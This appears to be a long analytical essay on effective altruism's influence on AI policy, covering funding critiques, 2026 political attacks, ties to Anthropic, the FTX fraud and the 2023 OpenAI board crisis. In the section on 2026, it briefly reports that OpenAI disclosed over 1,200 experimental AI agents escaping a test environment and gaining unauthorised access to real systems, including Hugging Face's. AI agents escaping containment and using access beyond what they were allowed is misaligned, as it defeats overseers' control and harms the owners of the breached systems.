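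Politico interviewed two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who feared that warnings of extinction would use up Congress's limited attention. They disagree with Jeffries about regulation in general, since they want Congress to act on bias, misinformation and privacy. But Raji, like Jeffries, thought licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licences that June because they looked "like picking winners".

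Researchers can use grant and staff records to help check whether Raji and Venkatasubramanian were right about attention, for instance by comparing what the fellows worked on with what Congress discussed. They would need other evidence to determine whether a licence would prevent a disaster or whom it would burden most.

### The attacks of 2026

The funding argument has since spread from newsletters to the American government. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups seeking strict regulation and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Sacks calls these groups the "Doomer Industrial Complex". By April 2026 he had left the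 post and launched an AI super PAC.

In September 2026, after several leaders of the AI industry called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover "a hoax". Effective altruism suits a Republican administration as an opponent because most of its members lean left: 70% did in a survey that Forlini (2026) cites in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

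The next month, the Stanford Review, a student publication, made a more detailed accusation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang's account begins in July, when OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, was a sponsor of SB 1047.

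Wang shows that the organisers have ties to the effective altruism movement. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the movement's main forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang's other evidence is weaker. Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but this must have been before the fund collapsed in 2022, and so before Hedley worked there. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so is unlikely to have trained him for a campaign to slow it.

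None of this shows that anyone planned the campaign before OpenAI's accident. Activists normally prepare proposals in advance, and CAIP openly said in 2025 that it wanted some ready for when a disaster made Congress willing to act. The network also cannot explain the accident, and the 1,300 people who signed the letter worked for the companies it would slow down.

A similar dispute surrounds Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September, saying that the companies were gambling with humanity's survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI developer Goertzel (2026) described him as a long-standing believer who timed his exit with the help of an effective altruist network, but accepted that his fear seemed heartfelt. The newsletter Obsolete replied that no paid campaign could get a post over 100 million views in a day, because if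 one could, the AI industry would have a better image. Both may be right, because friends can help time and publicise a message without being the reason the public cares about it.

Effective altruists have begun to respond to criticism of their movement. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour against the movement as it receives mainstream attention.

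Opinion polls are a problem for Sacks's theory. *The Influence Machine* cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44% a year earlier. They may be worried about their jobs or electricity bills, which are not particular concerns of effective altruists. The fear of extinction is more distinctive of effective altruists, but Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Donors have helped spread that idea for years and deserve some of the credit or blame for it. But AI executives have also repeated the warning, and the public has now seen AI agents break out of a test.

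### Too close to the companies

Sacks and Wang consider the movement hostile to AI development, while critics on the safety side consider it too comfortable with that development. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. His essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which CAIS launched in 2025. The same site published an essay by Hendrycks, who warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy machines.

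Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy have several ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and in 2023 an Open Philanthropy programme officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on its board. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the grant-maker after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. When Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Moskovitz's stake was expected to be worth billions. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that he was worried the company was moving too fast for society to control.

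Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy, and Pirate Wires reports that the company's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. These promises count against the charge of personal greed. They also mean the budget for AI safety could rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, which gives grant-makers and their grantees a reason to hesitate before supporting a rule that would hurt the company.

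The day before Anthropic's share sale, CAIS led the MisAnthropic Statement, which criticised the risks the company was taking and soon had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. A single bloc directed by Moskovitz would have been very unlikely to attack one of his most valuable investments. However, CAIS had received its exit grant three years earlier, so it may have had little left to lose.

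Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signatories included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and a leading advocate of faster AI development who uses the pseudonym Beff Jezos. They may well distrust Anthropic for different reasons from Hendrycks's. But Jeffries had accused Hendrycks of plotting to destroy open-source AI, and two and a half years later Wolf, one of the best-known figures in open-source AI, signed a statement from Hendrycks's organisation.

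## What do the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis show?

Critics who distrust effective altruists' advice on AI often point to two scandals. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have stolen billions of dollars. He had been one of the movement's largest donors. A year later OpenAI's board, which included two directors with close ties to the movement, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within a week.

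Jeffries says little about these events. His 2023 essay has one sentence on Bankman-Fried and a picture caption that repeats the words "massive crypto fraud". The essay predates the OpenAI crisis, which began nine days after the critic lynx responded to it on 8 November 2023. Other critics have made the case more fully.

### Bankman-Fried and the movement

According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when he met Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, in 2012. MacAskill advised him to "earn to give", or take a lucrative job in order to donate the income. Bankman-Fried became a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX, and sat on the board of the American branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019.

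Lawfare reports that Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, gave $160 million in 2022 to organisations aligned with the movement's causes. Groups connected to MacAskill, who advised the fund, received $33 million of it. In an October 2023 court filing, lawyers for the bankrupt exchange sought records of $6.5 million that they said FTX had paid CAIS between May and September 2022. From the New World, a newsletter opposed to SB 1047, therefore had some basis for calling CAIS "SBF-funded". But the payments ended well over a year before Scott Wiener introduced the bill, and Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than FTX did.

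A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven charges on 2 November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Techdirt puts the amount he stole from customers and investors at $10 billion.

### From the fraud to the ethics

Many critics see the theft at FTX as a product of effective altruism. Techdirt writes that earning to give proved susceptible to an "Ends justify the means" mentality. The reasoning begins with a 1971 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people owe as much to a child on the other side of the world as to one beside them. Effective altruists later extended the idea to people who may live centuries from now, as Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* recounts. If a donation can help that many people, a lie or a theft that pays for it may seem justified. According to Lawfare, the book *Stealing the Future* treats Bankman-Fried's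 effective altruism as the cause of the fraud.

Morris, in *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, calls Bankman-Fried "a born gambler" and quotes him as saying on FTX's podcast in 2020 that extra money matters less and less to someone who already has a lot, but that this is "a lot less true of donating". A man spending on himself gains little from a second billion dollars, so he should refuse to stake his first on a coin toss. But a donor who thinks the second billion would do as much good as the first should accept any bet with slightly favourable odds, and keep accepting. If each bet has a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing everything, each round raises the expected total by 2%, yet the chance of having anything left after ten rounds is about 1 in 840. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Bankman-Fried said he would play such a game with the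 Earth as the stake.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce. She said he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted that view.

The link between philosophy and crime is therefore plausible for Bankman-Fried himself, but harder to extend to the movement. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that anyone who had committed such a fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". Condemning a fraud after it has collapsed is easy, but a few months earlier, in his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had also warned against harmful acts that a calculation seems to justify.

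Events at Alameda in 2018 are better evidence, and they partly support and partly weaken the case against effective altruism. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published in Obsolete, recounts how early employees aligned with the movement tried to force Bankman-Fried out because he was dishonest and took reckless risks. When they failed, they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism that nobody should trust him. So the first people to act against him shared his philosophy. But the Centre kept him on its board until the following year, and the movement's leaders later helped him give away his fortune. The article blames a habit of relying on heroic individuals instead of building institutions that can survive a bad one. That explanation fits the facts at least as well as the claim that effective altruism permits theft, since most people who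 held the philosophy did not steal.

Neil Chilson's article in Reason shows how little an association with effective altruism adds to an argument about a law. He wrote that both SB 1047 and a federal bill drafted by the Center for AI Policy, along with their backers, were "closely tied to E.A. and longtermist funding". He objected that the federal bill would let a new agency require permits before companies developed software, attach arbitrary conditions, and halt research on a model that proved too competent. Open-source projects would also have to verify the identity of every user. These objections are serious, and would be equally serious whoever had funded the drafting.

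A donor's character matters less in judging a bill, which anyone can read, than in judging a charity that accepts money from a fraudster or a company that promises to police itself. The charity and the company are asking for trust, and past misconduct is a reason to withhold it.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had asked for this kind of trust. A non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 its six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at the think tank CSET; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

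On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", in an announcement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for the weekend, and Brockman resigned. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered Altman and Brockman a research division of their own. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men came back, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and Sutskever signed it too.

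The staff had money at stake, since the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. On 22 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him.

Many people in Silicon Valley immediately blamed effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors had misapplied their "religion" of effective altruism and could have delayed the benefits of AI. Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was slightly more careful, saying that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value (quoted in Roberts, 2023).

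Critics disagreed about how many of OpenAI's directors were effective altruists. Before the crisis, an OpenAI spokesman had said that none were. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* said that all the remaining directors had explicit or tacit links to the movement, while the news site Semafor counted three with "deep ties". Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so OpenAI's denial was misleading at best.

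The evidence tying D'Angelo to effective altruism is thin. Semafor pointed out that he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Obsolete searched the movement's main forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Obsolete also noted that Semafor had once taken $10 million from Bankman-Fried. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, which is hostile to the movement and connects the board with Bankman-Fried, concedes that the effective altruist label does not fit every director.

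Sutskever worried about dangerous AI but was not part of the effective altruism movement. If that worry made someone an effective altruist, Altman would be one too, because he signed CAIS's statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Two of the four board members who fired Altman had documented ties to effective altruism, and they needed the votes of the other two.

### Candour, control or ideology?

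The directors have denied that they acted to slow AI down. A week after Altman's return, Toner said that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and was not motivated by a desire to slow OpenAI's work. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* also quotes her remark about supervision. Shear asked about the reasons when he took the job, and *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes him as saying that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

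OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI never released the full report. The new directors gave Altman back his board seat the day they published the summary, and they had an interest in a mild verdict on him, but they had much less reason to clear their predecessors of an ideological motive.

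Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later put most of the participants under oath. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, recorded on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo before the dismissal. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed, and had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

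Testimony at the 2026 trial was similar. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Newsday). McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, complaints from senior staff and "repeated crisis events" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati, who is not known to belong to the movement, said Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman blamed misunderstandings and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The court dismissed Musk's claims, but they concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

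Sutskever's evidence also has weaknesses. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked several of her accounts with the people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety board's review. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or what Altman had wanted. He called the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

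A struggle for control may explain some of the haste. In October, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and he testified that at one point he had supported removing her from the board. According to a comment in *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, Altman and the outsiders had been deadlocked over new directors, and expelling Toner would have let Altman choose them, so the outsiders may have acted quickly while they still had the votes.

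Two pieces of testimony fit the ideological reading better. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever recalled that the others were more supportive than he was and that Toner had suggested it, but Marketing AI Institute reports that she called this false. Her remark about the mission is easier to defend than it sounds, since OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, not to preserve itself. Because both episodes came after the vote, they show how far some directors were willing to go once the staff had rebelled, but not why they had dismissed Altman.

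Safety and candour overlapped in this dispute. One of the alleged lies was about a safety review, and McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". The directors' belief that AI could be dangerous probably made them less patient with Altman, but the complaints came largely from his own executives.

### From conduct to law

The two affairs are almost opposites, as Obsolete observed at the time. Nobody at FTX could restrain a founder whom effective altruists had helped make famous, whereas two people with ties to the movement tried to restrain a founder at OpenAI and lost. Anyone who concludes from FTX that powerful executives need independent supervision should have some sympathy for what the OpenAI board attempted, however badly it went about it.

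Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances much AI safety work, told Semafor that the OpenAI board crisis showed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism, and that the world should not rely on them. Toner and McCauley argued for regulation in The Economist on 26 May 2024, the day Jeffries attacked SB 1047. They wrote that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and called on governments to act.

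Their argument is sound within limits. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not keep him out once the staff and Microsoft sided with him. A company cannot escape a statute by threatening to move its employees to a competitor. But the failure of one board does not show that a public agency would judge AI any better. A critic such as Khosla could also reply that people who mishandled one company should not help design rules for the whole industry.

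The OpenAI crisis also supports Jeffries's distrust of corporate gatekeepers, whatever the departing directors believed about extinction risk from AI. His 2023 essay warned against entrusting AI to a few companies because the people in charge of them change, and within weeks OpenAI had replaced most of its board under pressure from its staff and its largest investor. Toner and McCauley share much of that distrust but want public oversight of these companies, while Jeffries wants the models to be available to everyone.
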